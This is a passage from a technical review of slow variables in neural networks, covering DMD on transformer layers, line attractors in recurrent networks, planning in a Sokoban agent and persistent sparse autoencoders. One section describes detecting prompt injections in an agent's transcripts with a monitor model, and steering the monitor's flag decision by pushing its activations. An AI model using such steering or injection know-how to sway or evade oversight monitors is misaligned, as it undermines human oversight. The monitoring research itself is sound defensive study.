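*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) applied DMD to seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each pair of snapshots contained the activations at one layer and at the next. The main model, Qwen2.5-3B, has 36 layers, which gives 3,600 pairs per subject.

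DMD used one matrix per subject to predict the next layer's activations, with an average error of 18%. On five subjects, Kayal and Dashti also tried predicting that activations would not change between layers. This gave an error of 24.5%, compared with 19% for DMD, so much of DMD's accuracy came from the similarity of neighbouring layers. The fit was very good in the middle of the network but failed completely at the first step, where the model converts tokens into its internal format.

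Kayal and Dashti then took the 50 modes that contributed most to each subject's activations as its fingerprint. For 72% of subjects, the most similar other fingerprint came from the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24% by chance. When they split each subject's questions in half and made a fingerprint from each half, 97% of the fingerprints from the first halves were most similar to the same subject's second fingerprint. A single mode scored only 44% on the category measure, and ten modes gave most of the improvement, so even here a subject's fingerprint needs several directions. Kayal and Dashti didn't check whether each subject's average activation would do as well, which is a serious gap because an average contains no dynamics.

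Time in this study runs from layer to layer within a single pass through the network. An eigenvalue of 0.99 would correspond to a relaxation time of 99 layers, but the model has only 36, and the next token starts again at the first layer. The results therefore don't show whether anything persists across tokens or conversation turns. Kayal and Dashti also ranked the modes by contribution rather than slowness, so the fingerprints are not sets of slow directions even along the layers. To study persistence, researchers would have to pair activations from the same layer at successive tokens. Kayal and Dashti cite earlier work by Mohamed Akrout that applied DMD along the text instead.

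### Encoders trained along the fast directions

The methods described so far look for quantities that change slowly. An alternative is to identify differences that the system quickly erases and train a network to ignore them. Zieliński and Hesthaven (2021), in *Discovery of Slow Variables in a Class of Multiscale Stochastic Systems*, start from a definition close to the slaving principle. They call a quantity y slow if there is a period long enough for everything else to settle into a pattern determined by y, but too short for y to change much.

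One method estimates where the system ends up from each recorded state once the fast variables have settled, by running the system briefly from that state many times and averaging the results. It then trains a network to predict that average from the original state. The network has a narrow middle layer with one unit per slow variable, and the outputs of these units are the extracted slow variables. States that differ only in their fast variables share the same target, so training pushes the narrow layer to give them the same values.

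The method includes a way to check the encoder. A small change in the fast variables should leave the encoder's output unchanged, so the encoder's gradient must be at right angles to the fast directions. In our example, a change in s₂ moves the activations along (2, 3). The measuring formula has gradient (3, −2), which is at right angles to (2, 3) because 2 × 3 + 3 × (−2) = 0.

To use this method, researchers need either the system's equations or the freedom to restart it from any state, and they must decide in advance how many slow variables to allow. Zieliński and Hesthaven also exclude systems in which noise causes sudden switches, which rules out some of the most interesting cases. We can copy the state of a recurrent agent in a simulated world and rerun it as often as we like. Each rerun of a transformer, however, adds different text to the context, so the runs may never settle to a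 common average.

Evangelou and colleagues used diffusion maps to find the variable for their simulated agents. This algorithm compares snapshots for similarity but ignores their order in time, so its outputs still need to be checked for slowness. Because their pooled data also reflected the noise setting, they trained a neural network that put the setting in one output and the state of the group in another. The same approach might help when researchers have to pool conversations with different system prompts. For language models, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a learned timescale to each feature, and *Priors in Time* (2025) separates the part of an activation that earlier context predicts from the part that is new.

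### Short recordings and position counters

In a theoretical paper also called *Slow Feature Analysis* (2003), Wiskott worked out the slowest possible outputs over a fixed period when the input places no limits on them. The slowest is half a cosine wave, the next slowest is a full wave, and the third is one and a half waves. An algorithm with as many adjustable weights as data points can produce these curves from any recording, even pure noise. This is a danger with language models, where one layer may have thousands of activations and a conversation only a few thousand tokens.

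Half a cosine wave falls steadily over the recording, and its correlation with a count of position is 0.99, ignoring the sign. Over 1,000 tokens, a position count scaled to variance 1 has an average squared change of 0.000012, about 8,000 times smaller than that of s₁. If the activations contain any trace of position, it will probably be the first variable extracted. They may well contain one, because a transformer has to keep track of word order.

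In *Time-Lagged Independent Component Analysis of Random Walks and Protein Dynamics*, Schultze and Grubmüller (2021) showed that TICA can produce apparent clusters from random walks, which by construction have no preferred states. For walks with 50 dimensions and 1,000 steps, the first two outputs at short lags were close to half a cosine wave and a full one. At longer lags the outputs changed abruptly. A simulation of a protein with 330 amino acids gave very similar results, so its clusters may also have been accidental. The results for a much smaller protein, recorded for the same length of time, looked nothing like those for a random walk.

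Clusters in one long conversation are therefore weak evidence that a model has distinct personas. Researchers can check such a result by running the same analysis on random walks of equal length and dimension, and by fitting the directions on some conversations and measuring how slowly activity along them changes in others. Subtracting the average activation at each position across conversations removes a simple position counter, but it would also remove a real change that happens at the same pace in every conversation, such as a gradual drift away from the assistant's character.

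A conversation also contains far fewer independent readings of a slow variable than tokens, and the slower the variable, the fewer there are. If a variable has a relaxation time of 2,000 tokens, a conversation of 10,000 tokens contains only about 2.5 independent readings of it, so collecting 1,000 would take about 400 such conversations.

### Why extraction cannot show an effect on behaviour

Suppose the agent in our example chooses its action from the sign of s₂ alone. Slow feature analysis, TICA and DMD still rank s₁ first, although s₁ does not affect the action. A second agent could have identical activations but actions that depend on s₁. The algorithms would return the same ranking for both agents, and we cannot tell from the activations alone which agent we have, however much data we collect.

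Recording the actions as well helps only partly, since a slow direction may predict actions because the topic of the conversation affects both. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they cannot say whether the models rely on the directions they found, because they did not intervene on them. Only an intervention such as the control test could distinguish the two agents, and it would have to change s₁ without changing s₂.

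## Slow variables in recurrent networks and reinforcement-learning agents

Recurrent networks are well suited to such an intervention. Everything a recurrent network retains from earlier inputs is in its recurrent state, which researchers can copy and edit, then restart the network from. They can also calculate how any state would change in the next step, so they can search for slow regions directly instead of waiting for the network to pass through one during a recording.

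### Fixed points and slow points

Let h be the recurrent state and F(h) the state one step later, with the input held constant. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed searching for states that barely change. For a network that updates in steps, this means minimising

q(h) = ½|F(h) − h|²

If q is zero, h is a fixed point and the network would stay there. A slow point is a state where q is small but not zero. The search starts from many states the network has visited and adjusts each one to reduce q. It also finds unstable fixed points, which running the network until it stops would normally miss because the state moves away from them.

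Sussillo and Barak tried the search on a network of 1,000 units that stored three bits. A brief input pulse could set each bit to +1 or −1. From 600 starting states they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddles, which attract the state from every direction except one. As the researchers strengthened a pulse from zero, the state came closer to a saddle and, past a certain strength, crossed to a different memory. These attractors and thresholds arose in training, not by design.

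Trained networks often have slow points where we might expect fixed points. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) attributes this to training covering only a finite time, whereas a fixed point holds a state forever. Suppose a quantity h grows by h² + 0.0001 at each step. It never stops growing, but it takes roughly 300 steps to pass through the region around zero. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) describes bottlenecks like this in networks trained on memory tasks. In *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), networks had to classify an image after a delay, and after long delays they were more accurate on classes with slower slow points.

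### Line attractors

Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small disturbance by a matrix, and a slow variable shows up as an eigenvalue of that matrix just below 1. A line attractor is a continuous row of fixed points, with an eigenvalue of 1 along the row and smaller ones across it. Two units are enough to make one:

next h₁ = 0.6h₁ + 0.4h₂

next h₂ = 0.4h₁ + 0.6h₂

Any state with h₁ = h₂ stays fixed. From (1, 0) the state moves to (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), and settles at (0.5, 0.5). An input that briefly adds 0.1 to h₁ eventually leaves both units permanently 0.05 higher, so the position on the line h₁ = h₂ is a running total of past inputs.

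If we change both 0.6s to 0.59, the line of fixed points disappears. The eigenvalues become 0.99 and 0.19, which give relaxation times of 99.5 and 0.6 steps, so the position along the line is still a slow variable. According to *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024), tiny changes can also destroy other continuous attractors, but trained networks keep a slow manifold, a surface that the state approaches quickly and then drifts along slowly.

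In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found approximate line attractors in networks that judged whether a review was positive or negative. They studied four types of recurrent network and three sets of reviews. In their main example, a network trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. Words such as "delicious" pushed the network's state towards one end and words such as "mediocre" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

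The slowest direction had a relaxation time of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100, which is a clear but modest gap. The average review was about 175 words long. Over 175 tokens, the slowest direction would keep 84% of a word's effect and the next two only 17%.

With no input, the state settled near a fixed point within a few steps from any starting point. Two copies of the network with different histories would therefore stay apart on the line if both then read neutral words, so the position is not a driven variable. The position also affects the verdict, because the output weights point along the line.

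The position satisfies closure less well. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), a network learned an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four. It had a line attractor, plus other directions in which the effects of these two words soon faded. If two reviews have reached the same point on the line but the latest word in only one of them is "not", the next word will move them differently. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found that the linear approximation had an error of about 10% per step, and the errors accumulated so much over a whole review that it classified reviews far worse than the network did. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) instead fits polynomial equations on curved surfaces, which can describe slow motion that a linear approximation misses.

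The sentiment networks mostly count positive and negative words, and a simple model that ignores word order was almost as accurate on Yelp (93.4%, compared with 95.1% for the main example network). *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that networks that choose among N classes typically need N − 1 such dimensions, so the number of slow variables depends on the number of possible answers. These variables accumulate evidence about one text and reset for the next, so they are accumulators rather than dispositions.

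A network can also store information indefinitely without having a slow variable. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network to report whether it had read an odd or even number of 1s. It learned from short sequences but also worked on sequences of 10,000 digits. If the digits are random, the stored answer flips half the time, so its autocorrelation is zero after a single step and it fails the test of persistence. It still passes the test of independence from input, because two copies that start with different answers and then read the same digits will always give different answers.

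### Learned time constants

The position on a line attractor is slow because of the learned connections, even when the individual units are fast. Another possibility is that training makes some of the units themselves slow. Ichikawa and Kaneko (2022), in *Bayesian inference is facilitated by modular neural networks with different time scales*, tested this with a guessing task. At each step, a network received a noisy signal and had to estimate the true value behind it. The true values came from a distribution whose mean and spread changed about once every 33 steps. The best estimate is

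w × signal + (1 − w) × mean of the distribution

where w is the variance of the true values divided by that variance plus the variance of the noise. If these variances are 0.25 and 0.2, w is 0.56, so a signal of 0 from a distribution with mean 0.5 should give an estimate of 0.22. The network was never told the mean or spread. It had to build up a prior, its expectation about the true value, from earlier signals.

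In their first experiment, Ichikawa and Kaneko imposed the structure by connecting 150 fast neurons to the input and output, and 50 slow neurons only to the fast ones. Each neuron moved a fraction α of the way to its new value at every step, with α set to 1 for the fast neurons. The network was most accurate when the slow neurons had an α of 0.1 to 0.2, and those neurons then held most of the information about the prior. With an α of 0.01, they were too slow to keep up with changes in the distribution, and the fast neurons held much of the information instead.

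The second experiment is more relevant to whether slow variables arise by themselves. It used 80 neurons with no imposed modules, and training could adjust each neuron's α, which started near 0.5. During training, the values split into one group near 1 and another near 0.1. Without feedback, a neuron with an α of 0.1 would have a relaxation time of 9.5 steps, long enough to average several signals but shorter than the usual time between changes in the distribution. The fast neurons also developed much stronger connections to the input and output.

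To see which neurons held the prior, Ichikawa and Kaneko replaced the state of one group with its state from a run with a different distribution, keeping the other group and the current signal unchanged. Swapping the slow neurons' state changed the estimate more. This is good evidence of control because each transplanted state came from the network's own activity, although the combination of the two groups' states might never occur naturally. Training produced the split between slow and fast neurons, their wiring and their division of labour, but the researchers supplied an adjustable speed for each neuron and a task that rewarded having two speeds. In their first experiment, where all the neurons had the same speed (α = 1), both modules held the prior.

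Slow components do not always govern fast ones. In *Attractor metadynamics in terms of target points in slow–fast systems*, Wernecke, Sándor and Gros (2018) studied three neurons with slowly changing thresholds. At each moment they calculated where the fast variables would settle if the thresholds stopped changing, and measured how far the network was from that point. In one regime, making the thresholds change more slowly brought the network closer to the point, as the slaving principle predicts. In another, the distance stayed about the same however slowly the thresholds changed, so the fast variables were not following the thresholds.

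### Plans in an agent that plays Sokoban

Agents are harder to analyse than classifiers. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most tools for studying recurrent states come from language processing and are poorly suited to linking the environment, the agent's state and its behaviour. The best-studied case is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times per move. It learned by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

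Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. One probe predicted, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the agent kept working on its plan while it waited. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

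Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. The agent's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number on a square generally means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. All three groups of researchers also changed the plan:

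| Study | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Make the agent walk a longer route | Worked in 90–99% of attempts (28–34% with random changes) |
| Bush and colleagues | Make the agent push a box along a longer route | Worked in 56–81% of attempts (4–32% with random changes) |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Redirect a box on hard levels | Worked in 49% of cases, or 82.5% if any sensible alternative direction counts |
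| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Change the box-movement channels | Produced a different chosen action in 86% of cases |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Change the channels for the next action only | Produced a different chosen action in nearly 100% of cases |

The plan clearly passes the control test. However, the most effective intervention was on channels that hold only the next action, so a strong effect on behaviour is not evidence that a variable is slow.

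An editable plan also doesn't have to persist. The whole board is visible, so an agent could work out the same plan again at every move, which would make the plan a driven variable. The 2024 study also found an editable plan in an agent with no recurrent state, which has to recompute its plan at every move. The 2025 study provides the strongest evidence that the recurrent agent carries its plan forward. The researchers erased what the path channels had retained from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the latest observation. This cut the number of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. To allow for the different numbers of channels, they also repeated the test on a random 37 of the path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%. The agent therefore relies on its carried state, though some of the damage may come from losing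 unfinished calculations rather than a settled plan.

Some parts of the plan last longer than others. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and the information then passes to a short-term channel. Each completed move erases its square from the plan, so the plan as a whole keeps shrinking, but the part for the last box can stay in place while the agent deals with the others.

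Edited plans often don't last. Bush and colleagues had to repeat part of their intervention at every step, and in the 2024 study the agent usually found a better plan once the editing stopped. Where two routes were equally good, editing could lock the agent into one of them. According to the 2025 study, such a choice can become stable because the channels for competing directions suppress each other, so a slightly stronger route quickly eliminates the other. None of these studies reports a relaxation time for the plan. Researchers could estimate one by bringing two copies of the agent to the same board by different routes and measuring how long their plans differ.

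### Goals that last beyond one episode

The agent forms a new plan for each level, so a plan is not a disposition. Its tendency to push boxes onto targets, preferably by short routes, stays the same across levels. The 2025 study traces this tendency to the weights, which extend routes from boxes and targets a few squares at a time, so that short routes usually connect first. Multiplying some of these weights by 1.4 helped the agent keep longer routes stable and solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. The researchers describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Even if that is right, the agent's lasting goal is a frozen parameter during play, and only its plan varies.

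In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent received its goal as an input and moved towards places that it represented similarly to the goal. When the researchers gave one patch of a room the same representation as the goal, the agent often made a detour through it on the way to the real goal. The representation therefore affects behaviour, but the goal comes from outside and stays fixed unless someone changes it.

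Subgoals within a task are more promising candidates, because they change while the weights stay the same. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a small transformer on records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. Probes could identify the current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards. This readout is partial and does not show that the network carries the subgoal from one step to the next. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) proposes that language models work out the current goal again from the prompt at each step. If so, a goal could stay the same throughout a task without a slow variable to store it.

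## Language-model features that persist across tokens

If a language model recomputes its goal at every step, it may also recompute the topic of a document or the mood of a conversation. These quantities could still appear to change slowly, and researchers have begun to measure how long they last in transformers.

### Persistence without a recurrent state

A transformer has no recurrent state, but each token's activations depend on a context that barely changes from one token to the next. Attention takes weighted averages of information from the earlier tokens.

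A simple example shows how slow such an average can be. Give every token a random score, independent of the others, and let z be the average of all the scores so far. The correlation between z at token t and z at τ tokens later is

√(t/(t + τ))

Over 100 tokens, this correlation is 0.71 starting from token 100 and 0.95 starting from token 1,000. So z has no fixed relaxation time and changes more slowly as the text grows, even though it only summarises random scores. Real attention weights tokens unequally, but it can produce slowness in the same way.

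*Priors in Time*, by Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues, measured how closely the activations in two language models follow the context. A weighted sum of the activation vectors at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one, whereas 500 random directions would account for about 22% in a layer with 2,304 activations. The autocorrelation of the activations also depended on the position in the text, as it does for z. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rose steadily as the text went on, which counts against the hope that a few slow variables would be enough.

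An agent's behaviour can also persist because its earlier responses remain in the transcript. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that agents attend strongly to their own previous responses and tend to imitate them, which limits exploration. In identical task states, agents with a longer context showed more of this inertia. The researchers used this difference to train models to prefer the kind of action they would take with a shorter context, which reduced the inertia and improved performance across eight agent environments and a research task.

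### How long ordinary features last

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, by Haoyan Luo, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and Mateja Jamnik, first examines ordinary sparse autoencoders, which process each token separately. The researchers trained them on two small open models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Every feature has a direction, the pattern it contributes when the autoencoder rebuilds the model's activations. Let p be how far the model's activations point along that direction. The persistence of the feature after τ tokens is

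R(τ) = (average p, τ tokens after the feature is active − overall average p) / (average p while it is active − overall average p)

R is 1 if the rise in p has lasted in full and 0 if p has returned to its usual level.

Luo and colleagues compared natural documents with a shuffled control, in which neighbouring sentences always came from different documents. Each sentence still made sense, but the text had no overall topic. In natural documents, median persistence was clearly above zero even after 512 tokens, the longest lag tested. In shuffled text, it fell to about zero much sooner. They fitted both declines with a power law, τ^(−β), where τ is the lag, and β was about 0.32 for natural documents and 0.9 for shuffled text. On these curves, a tenfold increase in lag leaves 48% of the persistence in natural documents and 13% in shuffled text.

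A power law has no single relaxation time. We would expect this shape if relaxation times of every length were present, in which case a few slow variables would not be enough to describe the dynamics. But the curves are medians over many features, so they cannot show whether any single feature follows a power law.

The researchers also found that a feature's past activity helps only slightly to rebuild the model's current activations. On Pythia, activity from one token earlier removed 0.89% of an ordinary autoencoder's error, and activity from 32 tokens earlier removed 0.22%. On Gemma, the reduction was about 0.40% at one token and 0.02% at 16. Activity from shuffled text did not reduce the error.

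### A learned timescale for each feature

The new autoencoder gives each feature two values. One is a(t), its activation at the current token. The other is a running state,

h(t) = λh(t − 1) + (1 − λ)a(t)

The autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations from h and learns a separate λ for each of its 16,384 features. If carrying a feature's past activations forward helps to reconstruct later activations, training raises its λ. Suppose a feature's activation is 1 at a single token and 0 afterwards. With λ = 0.5, its state is 0.5 at that token, then 0.25, then 0.125. With λ = 0.99, its state starts at 0.01 but is still 0.0037 after 100 tokens.

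The relaxation time is −1/ln λ, so we can convert the learned values to tokens:

| λ | Where it occurs | Relaxation time (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Median feature, Pythia-160M | 0.5 |
| 0.44 | 95th percentile, Pythia-160M | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | For comparison | 1.4 |
| 0.70 | Slowest listed example, Pythia-160M | 2.8 |
| 0.92 | Slowest listed example, Gemma-2-2B | 12 |
| 0.99 | For comparison | 99.5 |
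| 0.999 | Upper limit set by the researchers | 1,000 |

Luo and colleagues describe a broad range of timescales, with many fast features and a small tail of slow ones, but these timescales are quite short when measured in tokens. The median feature on Pythia loses 87% of its state at every token, and even the slowest example on Gemma lasts only about half a sentence. The training setup does not seem to explain the short timescales. Starting λ, the fraction of state kept per token, at values from 0.1 to 0.9 gave nearly the same final median, and lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.122 to 0.151. Larger models tended to have slower features, but the median for Pythia-12B was still only 0.338, or 0.9 tokens.

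This is compatible with the measured persistence of over 500 tokens, because R describes the language model's own activations, whereas λ describes memory that the autoencoder adds. If the model's activations at each token already reflect the topic, they can trigger the topic feature repeatedly, and the autoencoder's memory of it adds little. So λ is not the relaxation time of anything inside the language model. It is still a useful guide to which features last, because features with a higher λ also had higher measured persistence.

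The smoothness results also need careful interpretation. The researchers scored each active feature by its largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activations, so a lower score means a smoother feature. They called the 1% of features with the highest λ "slow" and the 50% with the lowest λ "fast".

| Quantity | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| State h of slow features | 0.05 | 0.03 |
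| State h of fast features | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Activation a of slow features | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary autoencoder features | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The states of slow features are very smooth, but the activations that feed them fluctuate more between tokens than ordinary features do. Luo and colleagues note that part of this smoothness comes from the update rule, which multiplies every change by 1 − λ.

Most of the slow features the researchers list correspond to topics, such as cosmology, ethnic conflict and cancer research. The fast ones respond to particular strings, such as "all of" or a command that creates a database table. Slow features were relatively more active at punctuation and conjunctions, and fast ones at nouns. None of the listed examples looks like a disposition of the model itself. Even the closest, a feature for self-acceptance and emotional support in stories of personal growth,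 is a property of the text.

### Predicting the subject from slow features

To find out what the slow features hold, Luo and colleagues joined passages from five subjects in the MMLU benchmark and trained a probe to name the subject at each token. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the probe rates a token from a given subject above a token from another. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. These are the results on Gemma:

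| What the probe could use | AUC with 1% of features | AUC with all features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features, in random order | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary features averaged over time (λ = 0.9), in random order | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent features, in random order | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent features, slowest first | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1%, or about 164 features, predicted the subject nearly as well as the whole set. Since training never used subject labels, this is good evidence that slowness helps locate information about the topic. But averaging all the ordinary features over time gave the best prediction in the table, though it rebuilt the model's activations much less accurately. Predicting the subject may therefore depend largely on pooling weak evidence from recent tokens.

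A second analysis supports this. In one text that joined four subjects, the researchers compared the slow features at every pair of tokens. The similarity between states h was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects, compared with 0.03 higher for the activations a of the same features.

The slow features do not form a distinct group and show no sign of the gap that the separation test requires. When the researchers widened the set from the slowest 1% to the slowest 80%, the subjects became steadily harder to tell apart, with no natural cutoff.

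### Assigning slow roles in advance

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, decided before training which features should be slow. They reserved 20% of the features for high-level content and trained them to be more alike at neighbouring tokens of one text than at tokens from different texts. They trained the other 80% only to reconstruct what the first group missed. On Pythia-160M, the high-level features had a smoothness score of 0.09, compared with 0.17 for the rest. The high-level features clustered by subject, while the others clustered more by part of speech.

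This approach finds slow features partly because it is trained to find them, and the choice of comparison token affects what the autoencoder learns as slow. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a randomly chosen earlier one instead of its neighbour, probes became better at identifying which question a token came from and worse at identifying its part of speech. Training features to be slow also doesn't guarantee that they will be. When Luo and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on Pythia, the supposedly slow features were less smooth than the others (0.18 against 0.11), the opposite of the original finding. The two studies agreed on Gemma, but measured persistence did not clearly separate the two groups of features on either model.

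Bhalla and colleagues provide evidence of control, which smoothness alone cannot. They steered Gemma along 30 features and graded whether the output contained the intended content and stayed coherent. High-level features balanced the two better than ordinary features, which often made the model repeat a single word when steered strongly. The high-level features therefore affect what the model writes about, but these results do not show whether they could also change how it behaves across many subjects.

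Lubana and colleagues used attention to divide each activation vector into a part that earlier activations predict and a part that is new. To check the division, they separated the slow and fast fluctuations in the original activations and compared each part with both, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow fluctuations and 0.18 with the fast ones. The new part was more similar to the fast fluctuations, as were ordinary sparse autoencoders.

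In 50 synthetic stories with clear boundaries between events, the predictable part was similar at tokens within one event and much less similar across events. It is therefore a meaningful slow signal that follows the story's events.

### Slow features or slow documents

Documents usually stay on one topic for hundreds of words, so a topic feature may be a driven variable, changing slowly only because the text does. In the shuffled control, where the sentences came from different documents, the persistence of the same features in the same models fell much faster. Luo and colleagues present this as evidence that features reflect the continuity of a document. It also suggests that the features' persistence comes mainly from the document, which supports the driven-variable explanation.

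Shuffling the sentences leaves each one coherent, so the control is not decisive. Some of the persistence left in the shuffled documents could come from coherence within sentences, and some could be a trace the model retains after a sentence ends. To separate the two, researchers would need to measure persistence from the point where the topic changes.

Bhalla and colleagues found one hint of such a trace when they joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The most active features generally switched on and off where the passages met, but some kept firing in later passages on unrelated subjects. The researchers suggest that the model may retain past context, but the earlier passages were still in the context window, where attention could reach them.

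In another experiment, Luo and colleagues followed a passage with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. They tracked groups of features that tend to be active near each other. These groups were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens. Because only the later text differed, the result shows that the features follow their input. Testing whether they are independent of input would require following two different openings with the same document.

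### A monitor that reads another agent's transcript

The most practical experiment in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. Gemma-2-2B monitored transcripts of an agent based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. All the attacks in these transcripts had failed, so the monitor could not detect an injection from a harmful action that followed it.

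Researchers trained a probe to recognise injections from Gemma's activations at the end of the suspicious text, then applied it up to 350 tokens later without retraining. Fast features and ordinary autoencoders gave the strongest signal at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance. Slow features kept a clearer signal at longer distances.

The autoencoder's memory can explain little of this. To retain a tenth of its state for 350 tokens, a feature would need a λ of 0.993, but the slowest listed example has a λ of 0.92. Gemma's activations must have kept triggering the slow features, presumably because the injected text was still in the context. Luo and colleagues suggest that carried state and repeated activation both contribute.

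The researchers also asked the monitor whether it should flag the transcript. At the last token of the question, they pushed the monitor's activations along a direction built from the slow features. This made "yes" or "no" more likely, depending on which way they pushed, and the effect was larger than for any other set of features they tried. Slow features can therefore influence the monitor's verdict. But the researchers intervened just before the answer, so the result does not show that a state formed hundreds of tokens earlier had the same influence.

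The test provides even less evidence about the agent, because Llama had chosen the actions, Gemma only read the transcript, and the experimenters never intervened on Llama's activations. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not establish an effect on the original agent's behaviour. The agent also had not carried out the attacker's instruction in any of the attacks they used, so these transcripts could hardly show a persistent signal leading to a harmful action.

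### Emotion in a model's activations

A mood would be a more natural candidate for a slow variable than a topic, since it could affect replies on any subject. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) tested whether information about the user's emotion persists in the activations of fine-tuned versions of two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B. The models wrote replies of up to 512 tokens to emotional messages. A probe was then used to predict the emotion in the original message from the activations at different points in the reply, up to 400 tokens in.

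The signal faded with distance, at a rate that depended on the emotion. Anger and fear lasted longest, while positive emotions soon gave way to a neutral state. The study relates this to the behaviour of an assistant, which may stay calm and sympathetic throughout a reply to an angry or frightened user but acknowledges good news in a sentence and moves on.

That explanation also makes the result ambiguous, because the probe may have detected the reply's sympathetic wording. The user's message stayed in the context, yet its emotion became harder to detect as the reply went on. This suggests the activations mostly reflect what the model is writing at that moment. The emotion is also the user's, and a model can represent someone else's anger without any lasting mood of its own. A better test would place the same neutral reply after an angry message and after a happy one, and measure how long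 the activations differ.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent designed with an explicit emotional state, in which each new value depended on the previous one. This was enough to produce coherent changes in emotion over time and recovery after an adversarial disturbance. A control version that computed its emotion afresh from each turn showed no recovery and no hysteresis, meaning that its state did not depend on the path it had taken. An ordinary chatbot lies between these two designs, because it has no stored emotional state but can access the whole conversation at every turn.

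## Persistent regimes in chains of reasoning

A chain of reasoning, the working that a language model writes out before its answer, can run to thousands of tokens while the question stays the same, which makes it a good place to look for a lasting state. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) looked for a state that persists from sentence to sentence, governs how the activations change and can be identified from them. They compared base models with reasoning-tuned versions, which were trained further on long chains of reasoning.

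The candidate slow variable is the model's regime. At each sentence the model is in one of a few regimes, each with its own rule for how the activations change next.

### One step per sentence

Harrasse and colleagues collected written answers to questions from four benchmarks, three on mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP) and one on broader knowledge (MMLU-Pro). They split each answer into sentences and recorded one layer's activations at the last token of each sentence. An encoder called CEBRA then compressed each activation vector into a shorter vector z. In training, the encoder learned to give similar values of z to neighbouring sentences, and different values to distant sentences or sentences from other problems.

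The next step fits a switching model, which is linear within each regime:

z(t+1) = A z(t) + b + noise

Each regime has its own A, b and noise level. A transition matrix describes the switches between regimes from one sentence to the next. For example, suppose z is a single number and there is no noise. With A = 0.9 and b = 0.1, z drifts towards 1. If the regime then changes to one with A = 0.5 and b = −0.5, z moves from 1 to 0, then to −0.5 and −0.75, and continues towards −1. An observer who sees only z can infer the switch from the change in how z moves.

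Expectation-maximisation makes this inference for all the sentences together. It starts from guessed rules, estimates how probable each regime is at each sentence, and refits the rules using those probabilities as weights. The researchers repeated these steps 50 times. They also tried different numbers of regimes, K, and chose the one with the lowest value of

BIC = −2 ln L + n ln N

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, n is the number of adjustable values and N is the number of observations. The second term penalises extra regimes.

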